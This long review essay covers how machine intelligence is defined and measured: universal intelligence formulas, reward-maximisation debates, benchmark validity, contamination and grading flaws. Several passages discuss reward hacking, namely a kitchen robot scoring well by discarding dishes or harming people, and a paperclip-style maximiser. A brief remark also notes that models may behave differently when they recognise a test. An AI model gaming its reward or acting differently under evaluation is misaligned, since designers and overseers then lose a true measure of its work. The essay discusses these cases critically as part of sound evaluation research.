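There are infinitely many environments, so giving each the same positive weight would make the total infinite. Equal weights would be no use even for a finite set, because of the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They proved that all search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well when averaged equally over every possible problem. For example, if each of three closed boxes either holds a coin or is empty, and all eight ways of filling them count equally, a player who opens two boxes finds one coin on average. This is true whichever box she opens first and however she uses what she saw in it to choose the next.

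The theorem implies that no agent is better than another on average until someone makes an assumption about which environments matter more. Some critics, including Bruce Edmonds, have concluded from it that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which their measure does not use. The theorem also does not show that general intelligence is impossible in a world like ours. Most of the problems in the equal average have no pattern to find, whereas in our world a person who found ripe figs on a tree yesterday has good reason to look there again today.

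Legg and Hutter assume Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. They note that intelligence tests already rely on it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. Following the principle does not guarantee success. In another example, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and points to each in turn. A player who says "yes" gets the note, except that the man shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. By then, any sensible player says "yes" without thinking. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and live, which is why the measure uses average reward over many environments rather than success in one.

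*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as grounds for the formula. Even if simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, that alone does not show that simple environments should count for more when we judge an agent. Someone choosing a surgeon or a pilot, for example, would want to give the most weight to performance in complicated situations.

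### The choice of reference machine

The weights also depend on the reference machine, since a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Take just two environments, with complexities of 1 and 2 bits. Agent P earns a reward of 1 in the 1-bit environment and nothing in the other, and agent Q does the reverse. Their scores are

- P: 2^(−1) × 1 + 2^(−2) × 0 = 0.5
- Q: 2^(−1) × 0 + 2^(−2) × 1 = 0.25

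Another reference machine may swap the two complexities. P then scores 0.25 and Q scores 0.5, so Q counts as the more intelligent agent, though neither agent has changed.

Switching machines can change K only by a limited amount. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program, so the switch adds at most the length of that program to K, whatever the environment. A fixed number of bits hardly matters for very complex environments. But simple environments carry most of the weight, and a 100-bit translation program could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Legg and Hutter admit that a different machine can change the ranking of agents, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines are simple.

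Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how large the effect can be. They construct a reference machine that favors any chosen behavior a computer could carry out, even doing nothing. To favor doing nothing, the machine gives a very large weight to an environment that runs as normal while the agent does nothing but gives zero reward forever after any other action. With a large enough weight, doing nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

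They did the same to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. AIXI has to assume a reference machine to judge which environments are likely. If the tester uses a different one, AIXI's score can be almost the lowest possible. More experience may not help, because an agent that expects ruin from every untried action never tries one, so it never discovers that it was wrong. The choice of machine matters less for prediction. A system that only has to predict the next item in a sequence sees the right answer each time, so changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

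These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. The possibility of rigging the measure with such a machine is not by itself an objection to it, but nobody has found a neutral machine to use instead. Markus Müller imagined machines imitating one another at random, with shorter translation programs more likely, and looked for the machines that would appear most often in the long run. He found that the process has no stable long-run pattern. One could require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

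Without weights, one agent could be called better than another only if it gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. This partial order is useful for a smaller set of tasks, but over all the environments a computer could simulate, it ranks no agent above another. Leike and Hutter proved that for any two agents that behave differently, there is an environment that responds identically to both until their actions diverge and then rewards only one of them.

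### A definition that nobody can compute

Even with an agreed machine, nobody could calculate the scores exactly. Establishing K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, but some of those programs keep running, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever stop and give the right output. A search may keep finding shorter descriptions of an environment, but in general it can't confirm that it has found the shortest.

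Legg and Hutter accept this, and say that they are offering a definition of intelligence, which testers can then try to approximate. They compare it to randomness. Mathematicians can define a random sequence precisely, although no finite set of checks can prove that a given sequence is random. For a practical test, they suggest generating environments at random, running the agent in each and replacing K with a measure that also counts running time. Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure to build a test for people out of letter puzzles. Continuing a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, while c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d has a complexity of 14. (The answers are m and d.)

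Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took up the task for agents that interact with an environment and called it "not straightforward". Anyone who builds such a test must choose a programming language, a time limit and a finite sample of environments. The result is another benchmark, open to the usual questions about why it includes some items and not others.

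A high score also wouldn't show how the agent earned its reward. Leike and Hutter show that a long enough lookup table of AIXI's first moves scores nearly as well as AIXI. Such a table is a version of Block's Blockhead, and Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent succeeds through a clever algorithm or a gigantic table. They give some credit for learning quickly, since a fast learner starts earning reward sooner, but none for using less computing power. François Chollet's alternative, discussed later with his ARC-AGI tests, focuses on how efficiently a system learns.

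### Whether pursuing reward could produce intelligence

Reward could produce intelligence even if it is a flawed measure of it. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger has to recognize good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember those places and mislead other squirrels about them. The squirrel doesn't need a separate goal for each of these abilities.

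Silver and colleagues think almost any reward would produce general intelligence in a rich enough environment. For example, an agent might get one point for every round pebble it collects. At first it would need to recognize pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it would have to understand how tides move them, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company that quarries and shapes new ones. Legg and Hutter test for generality by putting an agent in many environments, but Silver and colleagues expect it to come from one reward in a single environment as varied as the real world.

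Part of the argument in "Reward Is Enough" is close to a truism. If nobody can collect a great many pebbles without understanding tides, then an agent that collects a great many understands tides. The riskier part is the conjecture that agents learning by trial and error will become that capable. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience this would take, and it acknowledges that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

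"Reward is Enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example. AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned openings, tactics and endgames from this reward alone, although earlier Go researchers had treated them as separate problems. So one simple reward can produce many skills within a game. But each of AlphaZero's networks could play only one game, so AlphaZero is weak evidence that reward produces abilities as varied as a squirrel's, let alone a person's.

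Silver and colleagues also argue that other methods are not enough on their own. Learning to predict gives an agent no basis for choosing actions, and imitating people limits it to what people already do. No one could learn how to build a nut harvester from a record of squirrels gathering nuts. The successes of today's leading language models can't show that reward alone is enough, because companies usually train them to predict human text first and use reward afterward.

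### Whether one number can hold every goal

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues object to the assumption that reward is a single number, or *scalar*. Animals have to balance hunger, thirst, pain and company, and a self-driving car has to balance speed, energy use and safety. Silver and colleagues say that one number can combine several goals by giving each a weight. But weighted sums miss some sensible compromises. Suppose a car can drive in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. With weights w and 1 − w, the first two score 10w and 10(1 − w), and one of these is always at least 5. The compromise scores 4 whatever the weights, so it is never selected.

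This is an argument against weighted sums, but there are other ways to get a single number. Scoring each option by the worse of its two results gives 0, 0 and 4, so the compromise wins. Vamplew and colleagues' stronger example is goals with strict priorities, such as "safety first, and speed only to break ties". No single number can represent such a ranking when both quantities can vary continuously.

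They also argue that the brain has no single reward signal. Dopamine, the usual candidate, mainly signals that a reward was better than expected, and the brain values food more highly when the animal is hungry. The point about hunger is weak evidence, since a single reward could also depend on how hungry the animal is. They concede that evolution, which selects only for reproductive success, produced creatures with many separate drives. That looks like one objective giving rise to several. They reply that an artificial agent would have to rebuild its own internals to do the same, so it is more practical to design it with several rewards from the start. This may be good engineering advice, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis.

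Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a single reward can express. They were examining an older idea of the computer scientist Richard Sutton, one of the four authors of *Reward is enough*, that every goal amounts to maximizing a sum of rewards. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among *histories*, the full sequences of what an agent observes and does, and among gambles over histories. A reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

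- *Completeness*: of any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- *Independence*: anyone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a gamble between an apple and chocolate to a gamble between a banana and chocolate at the same odds.
- *Continuity*: if an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, then some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana.
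- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step t to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends only on that step.

The last condition is new, and it makes it possible to add up rewards step by step. If u is the value of a history and r(t) the reward for step t, then

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

When two histories start with the same step, r(t) cancels out of the difference between them, and only the factor γ(t) remains.

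Some ordinary goals break these conditions. "Safety first" breaks continuity, because even a tiny risk of a less safe result outweighs any gain in speed. Goals with a limit attached can break independence. For example, a taxi company might want as much profit as possible, provided that its taxis are on time on average. Route A earns $1 and arrives on time, route B earns $3 and arrives a minute late, and route C earns nothing and arrives a minute early. The company prefers A to B, because B is late. But if a coin toss decides between the chosen route and C, the company prefers B, because B and C average $1.50 and are on time on average, while A and C average only $0.50.

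A preference for predictable results can violate the last condition. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses 0 or 1, and strongly prefers a predictable total. It should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express this preference, but one that also depends on the earlier result can.

Silver and colleagues' argument requires only that some reward lead to general intelligence, not that every goal fit into a reward. An agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might become very capable even though no reward can express the taxi company's goal. Bowling and colleagues say explicitly that they are examining Sutton's idea, not Silver and colleagues'.

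### Agents that design agents, and rewards that explain too much

In 2021, Samuel Allen Alexander asked whether any environment's rewards would lead an agent to design reinforcement-learning agents. People can design them, so a generally intelligent agent should be able to as well. An obvious approach is to reward the agent according to how good its designs are, but the environment would then have to score agents for general ability, and the best-known formula for that can't be computed. Silver and colleagues could reply that early humans weren't rewarded for designing learning machines either, and that the ability came with others that helped them find food and get on with neighbors. That is plausible, but it makes their hypothesis harder to test, because the hypothesis no longer specifies which rewards would lead to which abilities.

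Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, raises this kind of worry with examples from economics. The typical innovator can expect little or no financial reward, and most of the benefit goes to other people. A defender of the reward theory can count a sense of calling or personal fulfillment as reward too. But Glukhov argues that after enough of these additions, no one can say what the innovator is maximizing. If reward means money, the theory wrongly predicts what many people do, and if it means whatever people pursue, the theory explains nothing because it fits any behavior.

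Silver and colleagues anticipated this objection. They grant that one can always invent a reward to fit a given behavior, but they make the much stronger claim that abilities will emerge from simple rewards that nobody chose with those abilities in mind. Glukhov's charge therefore applies to loose uses of the idea, such as explaining a person's career afterward by the rewards it must have brought, but not to an experiment in which researchers fix a simple reward in advance, put an agent in a rich environment and see what it learns. A failure would still be hard to interpret, because the researchers could always blame the learning method or the environment.

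### Earning the reward without doing the task

An example from Silver and colleagues shows how an agent could maximize its reward without doing the intended task. They describe a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness and expect it to learn to recognize dirty utensils, remember where things go and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could also maximize cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents.

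In a milder version, the robot loses a point for each dirty item an inspector finds in the evening. A robot that washes up carefully after a family of five may miss three items and score −3, while one that throws all the dishes in the trash scores 0. Learning by trial and error favors whatever scores higher, so the better the robot is at learning, the more likely it is to start throwing the dishes away. The designers wanted a clean kitchen that people could still cook in, but they scored only the number of dirty items, which was easy to count.

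They can add a penalty for missing dishes, and then another for hiding dirty ones in the neighbor's garage, but someone has to think of each problem first. Glukhov concludes that much of the intelligence in a well-behaved robot comes from the people who write its rules. Vamplew and colleagues make a related point about the pebble collector, which they compare to the thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They would reward safety separately, which makes it easier to see what the agent has traded away, although someone still has to define safety.

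The robot with the full trash can has the higher score but is useless as a kitchen robot, so its reward is a poor guide to how well it does the job. The robot may still be intelligent, since finding a loophole can take considerable ability. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem only because it has no intended task apart from the reward. They note that their framework would become meaningless if an agent controlled its own reward, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to a person taking drugs.

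### Prediction as an alternative

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that would allow fair comparisons between people and AI. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held that a definition of a vague everyday concept can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory. Chen borrows his four standards for a satisfactory definition, which are that it should stay close to ordinary usage, be exact, be fruitful for research and be simple. After comparing six existing definitions, including reward maximization, Chen proposes defining intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from those predictions.

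Measuring an agent's predictions separately from its ability to benefit from them helps show why it failed, which a single total of reward can hide. For example, two gardeners might both lose their tomatoes to frost, one because he didn't see it coming and the other because he forecast it but had nothing to cover the plants with. They get the same reward, but only the first failed to understand the weather. Requiring an agent to benefit from its predictions also answers Silver and colleagues' objection that prediction alone gives an agent no way to choose its actions.

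A test based on this proposal faces the earlier difficulties again. The tester has to decide which predictions count and how much, and that choice determines whether a system that forecasts weather very well but predicts people very badly ranks high or low. The tester also needs a standard for "benefit". Using each system's own goals makes systems with different goals hard to compare, while using a standard the tester chooses means the tester is assigning rewards.

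## Whether a score shows the ability the test is named for

However a tester defines intelligence, the name of the test often covers much more than its items do. A benchmark of "reasoning" may consist entirely of school arithmetic problems, and a company whose model does well on it will tell customers that the model reasons well. This claim is justified only if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability it is named for. Psychologists call an ability such as reasoning a *construct*. They can't observe it directly, so they need an account of how it relates to the answers they can observe.

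### Three accounts of construct validity

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares three such accounts and asks which suits language models. GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems from 2021, makes a good test case because its makers recommended it for probing the informal reasoning of language models. A typical item might ask how many eggs a farmer has left after selling three boxes of twelve from a basket of fifty. Suppose model A scores 90% on GSM8K and model B scores 60%.

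Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that an ability gets its meaning from its lawful relations to other abilities and to behavior, which they called a *nomological network*. A researcher who follows them writes the network down before building any test. For example, good reasoners should also be good at continuing number sequences, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. They should tend to have good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but their emotional intelligence could be high or low. GSM8K then measures reasoning if scores on it fit this pattern. If one model beats another on GSM8K but does worse on syllogisms and planning, either the benchmark or the network is wrong, and the result alone doesn't show which.

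Samuel Messick, writing in 1989, and later Michael Kane argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a score and not to the test itself, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. "Model A will get most of a ten-year-old's math homework right" is a modest interpretation of the 90%, and some evidence that the homework resembles GSM8K would justify it. "Model A can tell whether a legal argument holds up" would need far more evidence.

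Denny Borsboom and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2004, under which a test is valid only if the ability exists and differences in the ability cause the differences in scores. For GSM8K to meet this standard, both models would have to have a reasoning ability, and A would have to lead by 30 points because it has more of it. If A leads because it was trained on more of the problems, GSM8K is not a valid measure of the difference in their reasoning, even if its scores correlate strongly with those of other tests.

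Freiesleben favors the network. He doubts that anyone can yet meet Borsboom's standard for language models, because researchers who look inside them have found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as adding numbers or locating Paris, but nothing comparable for reasoning. Messick and Kane's approach is easier to apply, but he thinks it gives researchers little help in working out what "reasoning" means. One objection to the network is that it comes from human psychology. Freiesleben replies that people will understand "reasoning" in the human sense anyway, so the human network is the right place to start, and researchers can revise it. They may have to, since some studies report models that score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory.

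Borsboom objects that correlations, however large, are not enough to show that a test measures an ability. This is a serious problem for benchmarks, because scores can correlate for reasons unrelated to the ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, gave 56 benchmarks to 53 models and found that a shared scoring format was a better predictor than a shared concept of how similarly two benchmarks ranked the models. Freiesleben accepts that a good fit with the network doesn't prove that reasoning ability causes the scores. But if it does, the expected correlations should appear, so a poor fit still counts against a benchmark.

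Desai and colleagues found evidence that BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, partly measures reasoning. One item says roughly that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that is bad at reasoning. Across the 53 models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, so some of the fairness they report may be due to better reasoning.

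### What the makers of benchmarks report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at how often the people who build benchmarks deal with these questions. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both benchmarks and language models. An AI model screened out papers that were clearly off topic, which left 522, and 29 experts cut these to 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark. The experts then answered 21 questions about each one. Among their findings:

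- 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but the experts judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12% took all their items from whatever data was easy to get.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid.

Together, the figures on definitions mean that only about two in five benchmarks came with a widely accepted definition of what they were testing. People who leave a word undefined can disagree about a system without disagreeing about any fact. Nguyen (2026) gives an example in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. One group of researchers called language models an early form of general intelligence, but Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, considered them less smart than a house cat. The group was impressed by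 the range of things GPT-4 could do, while LeCun was thinking of planning and an understanding of the world.

Using convenient data can make scores misleading in subtler ways. Some benchmarks reuse problems from AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. The problems therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score says little about how well it would handle awkward ones. Comparing scores without statistics can also mislead. If one model answers 82 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 78, the standard error of the difference is nearly 6 points, so the result is weak evidence that the first model is better.

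The review covers what papers say about their benchmarks, which is only a rough guide to how good the benchmarks are, because a test's validity doesn't depend on whether its makers argued for it. Some of the judgments were also debatable. When two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out many benchmarks that companies publish themselves, because it covers conference papers.

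### Whether any dataset can stand for general ability

Bean and colleagues want people to build benchmarks more carefully. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no amount of care could produce a benchmark of *general* ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. It has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

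Raji and colleagues argue that every dataset is finite, made by particular people at a particular time from the material they had. GLUE, a once-popular benchmark of "general language understanding", covered only English. Its makers collected 30 ideas for tasks in an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many of them for practical reasons such as licensing. ImageNet's makers called it the most comprehensive coverage of the visual world, but 45% of its pictures came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. Searching in Hindi instead of English would have produced quite different pictures of a wedding, or even of spices. Making a dataset larger would not solve the problem, because it would always leave something out. Raji and colleagues accept benchmarks for well-defined jobs such as transcribing speech, but they object to claims like Microsoft's in 2021 that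 beating the human score on GLUE's successor was a milestone toward general AI.

The best reply is that a finite sample can tell us about a population far too large to examine. A pollster doesn't need to interview the whole country. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define a model's generality in a way that fits this reply. It is Hernández-Orallo's weighted average again, taken over a population of tasks that may be infinite, with each task weighted by how often it comes up. If a tester draws n tasks independently from this population and scores each from 0 to 1, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average on the test is likely to be from the average over the whole population:

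P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

With 1,000 tasks, the chance of being off by 5 points or more is at most about 1.3%, however many tasks there are in the population.

This reply answers the complaint that datasets are finite, but not the one about how people choose what goes into them. Nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from, as a pollster has a list of voters. GLUE's makers didn't choose their tasks at random, so we can't use the formula to estimate how close a GLUE score comes to language understanding in general. Only 17% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used any random sampling. The reply does work once someone names a population, such as every request that a company's help desk received last year, and samples from it. Such a test could support a very broad claim about help-desk requests but, as Raji and colleagues rightly argue, not one about ability in general.

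### Scores that come out too high

A model can also score higher than its ability justifies. The simplest way this happens is *contamination*, where test items or close copies of them appear in the model's training data. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI programming for about two years. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, the model receives a real report of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and has to write the fix. Hidden automated tests then check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken.

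OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes using GPT-5 to test whether three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized the tasks. All three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Google's model could reproduce the problem and the fix, including line numbers, from a task's identification number alone. This shows that the models' training data included some of the answers, but not how much that raised their scores.

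Contamination is hard to avoid when the answers are public. Bean and colleagues note that models do significantly worse on newly written problems in the style of GSM8K, which probably means that some of their success on the original came from memory. OpenAI announced that its GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the score fell to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Memory may explain some of that drop, but the new version may also be harder, and the two scores alone can't separate these explanations.

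Shortcuts can raise scores without any leak, as when Clever Hans read his questioners' faces. In ImageNet, the object usually sits in the middle of the picture, so a program can do well without learning to find things at the edge. Developers can also tune a system to a test without showing it the answers. Bean and colleagues point out that when a field spends years trying to raise scores on one test, the methods that survive are those that suit that test. This effect seems to have been small for ImageNet, but it was large enough to matter for the ARC-AGI tests, which a later section covers.

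### Scores that come out too low

Scores can also understate ability, though this gets less attention. A model that replies "The answer is 14 eggs" may get no credit from a program that looks for exactly "14". In Bean and colleagues' review, 81% of the benchmarks used exact matching for at least some items. Missing tools have a similar effect, which is why GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, which can raise or lower their scores.

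A benchmark's grading can be wrong. OpenAI took the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59% of these tasks. Some tests required details that were never mentioned in the task. In one case, a fix failed unless it included a function called "get_annotation", though a programmer could solve the problem without it. Other tests checked for work that wasn't in the task description. One task described a single bug, but its tests also covered two others.

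The 59% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. This is well above the 5 to 10% that the research group Epoch AI had estimated earlier, and Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". If no model could pass those 82 tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a particular setting that the task didn't clearly ask for. That setting appeared in the model's written reasoning as part of a later version of the software, so passing the faulty test was fairly good evidence of contamination.

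Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve, because they will account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists across theoretical physics, all with answers that nobody could guess. They gave the problems to five AI systems that could search the web and write programs. At first, they marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on one problem it had failed and on several others. When they checked the others with the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Astra had answered all of those problems correctly, so its final score was 49 out of 50.

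Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but not lower it. This probably makes little difference here, since a model is unlikely to arrive by chance at the same wrong number as a specialist. The one remaining failure was on a problem that no system solved, and its intended solution depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

### Whether a score predicts useful work

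Even a clean test with a correct answer key may measure something other than what an employer needs. Programmers who maintain an open-source project want a change to pass the automated tests, but they also want code that others can read and that follows the project's conventions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers decided whether they would *merge* each change into the project, without knowing who or what had written it.

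METR also mixed in 47 changes by human programmers, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so some of their rejections reflect taste or an unusual reviewing setup. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests would not have been merged. The models scored 24 points lower on average when maintainers judged their changes than when automated tests did. Many of the rejections were for poor style, but others were because the change broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

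These results are a good reason not to read "60% on SWE-bench Verified" as "resolves 60% of real problems". They don't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because the models had one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the problems with the models' code. METR also assumed that maintainers would have rejected any change that failed the automated tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where a change that failed the tests was good. That seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that many of the tests reject correct work, but the samples are different and METR's is small.

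In June 2026, Cognition, a company that makes AI programming tools, released FrontierCode, a benchmark that uses the maintainers' standard from the start. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a test of whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. Hidden tests still check that the code works, but as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, maintainers also write a list of criteria for each task, including clean style and adherence to the project's conventions. The newsletter Latent Space reported that each task took over 40 hours to build and that the best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored about 13% on the hardest tasks. Models were then scoring above 50% on tests in the style of SWE-bench.

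Cognition's "FrontierCode 2.0" followed in October. In November, Anthropic's "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" reported a score of 49.1% on this new version for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. This score is not directly comparable with the 13% from five months earlier, which was for the hardest part of the original version. The November score suggests that the best available model still falls short of a maintainer's standard on about half of these tasks. However, the score depends on criteria that maintainers wrote in advance, and a maintainer looking at the finished code might forgive one fault and object to another that nobody had listed.

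TheoPhysEval is closer to paid professional work than a school exam is. A typical problem would take a leading specialist up to a day and is the kind of calculation a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Astra cost less than $3 per problem on average. Web access made little difference to most systems, and Astra still solved 46 problems without it. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature. An examiner might see that as contamination, but a physicist who needs a calculation has no reason to mind unless the model has seen the answer. The team can't fully rule that out, because some of the specialists used AI tools to work out their solutions.

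TheoPhysEval is a valid test of problem solving, which is what its full title promises, and it does not claim to test more. It reports that AI systems working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. A physicist has to decide which question is worth asking and turn it into something one can calculate, and the test's problems begin after both steps are done. A good researcher who gets stuck also looks for an easier problem that is just as interesting. TheoPhysEval says current systems are bad at this, but notes that this is the team's impression and has not been measured.

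A model's usefulness also depends on what its users want. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which many people treat as a test of intelligence, with their scores on LMArena, where people compare answers from different models and vote for the one they prefer. People did not consistently prefer the models that did better on the puzzles, and those models did not reliably do better on practical tasks such as answering questions and picking out names in a text. Dhar and colleagues conclude that "intelligence" benchmarks are a poor basis for judging models.

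The result about practical tasks supports that conclusion better than the result about votes does. People may vote for an answer because it is friendly or nicely laid out, and a test of reasoning should not be expected to predict that. In Messick and Kane's terms, the mismatch between puzzle scores and votes undermines one use of the scores but not others. It matters to a company choosing a model to chat with its customers, but matters little to one that needs a model to check engineering calculations.

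## Ordering systems by the set of tasks they can do

Two companies with different needs may rank the same models differently, and both can be right. But if one system can do every task another can do and at least one more, it is the more capable of the two, no matter how much anyone values each task.

To make this precise, a tester fixes a list of tasks T, a success threshold θ and a resource limit r, such as an hour or $10 per attempt. The set of tasks that system X can do is then

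S(X) = {t in T : X succeeds at t with probability at least θ, using at most r}

System B *dominates* system A if S(B) contains every task in S(A) and at least one more. Take three household robots and five tasks:

| Robot | Tasks it can do | Number of tasks | Total if task 5 counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (wash dishes), 2 (vacuum), 3 (water plants) | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4 (feed the cat) | 4 | 4 |
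| C | 1, 2, 5 (cook dinner) | 3 | 5 |

B dominates A. C is not comparable with either, because only C can cook and only A and B can water the plants. Mathematicians call this kind of ordering a *partial order*. It contains no cycles, but it can leave some pairs unranked.

A family that can buy only one robot may want a full ranking. Counting tasks puts B first with 4. If the family hates cooking and counts dinner three times, C comes first with 5. The two rankings differ only because the family's judgment about which tasks matter has changed. If each task i has a positive weight wᵢ, C beats B exactly when w₅ > w₃ + w₄, since the two robots share the other tasks. No positive weights can put A ahead of B.

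### Why the conditions come first

The tester has to fix the threshold before seeing the results, because changing it can reverse the ranking. Suppose one robot succeeds at the dishes 99% of the time and at the plants 60% of the time, while another succeeds at each 80% of the time. With a threshold of 50%, both robots can do both tasks. At 75%, the first can do only the dishes, so the second dominates it. At 90%, the second can do neither task, while the first can still do the dishes and so dominates.

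How systems rank can also depend on the resource limit. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place on the Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63. A buyer with $4 to spend per task would have had to run Fable at a lower setting, and probably wouldn't have seen a tie.

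Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. Suppose two systems each have an even chance of being able to do any given task, independently of each other. The chance that only the second can do a given task is 1/4, so the probability that the first can do everything the second can is 3/4 for one task, but only (3/4)²⁰, or about 0.3%, for twenty.

Real models are far from independent, since a new model can usually do most of what its predecessor could. But it may not be able to do all of it. GPT-6 Astra scored 6 points higher on the index than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis also found that it scored 68% on the programming test DeepSWE, where Sol had scored 72%. If the threshold on that test were 70%, only Sol would pass. Astra also scored about 45 points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, which tests models on tasks from 44 occupations and rates them with the Elo system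 used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means Astra would lose about 56% of direct comparisons with Sol.

### The weights in a published index

Ranking every model on one index requires choosing weights, and Artificial Analysis publishes the ones it uses. Version 5 of its index, released in October, gives office work, coding, science and a "general" category a quarter of the weight each. FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether models write mergeable code, counts for 15%. Knowing facts counts for 10%, and not guessing when the model doesn't know counts for 5%. These weights are sensible for a broad index, but a hospital would be unlikely to give mergeable code three times as much weight as not guessing.

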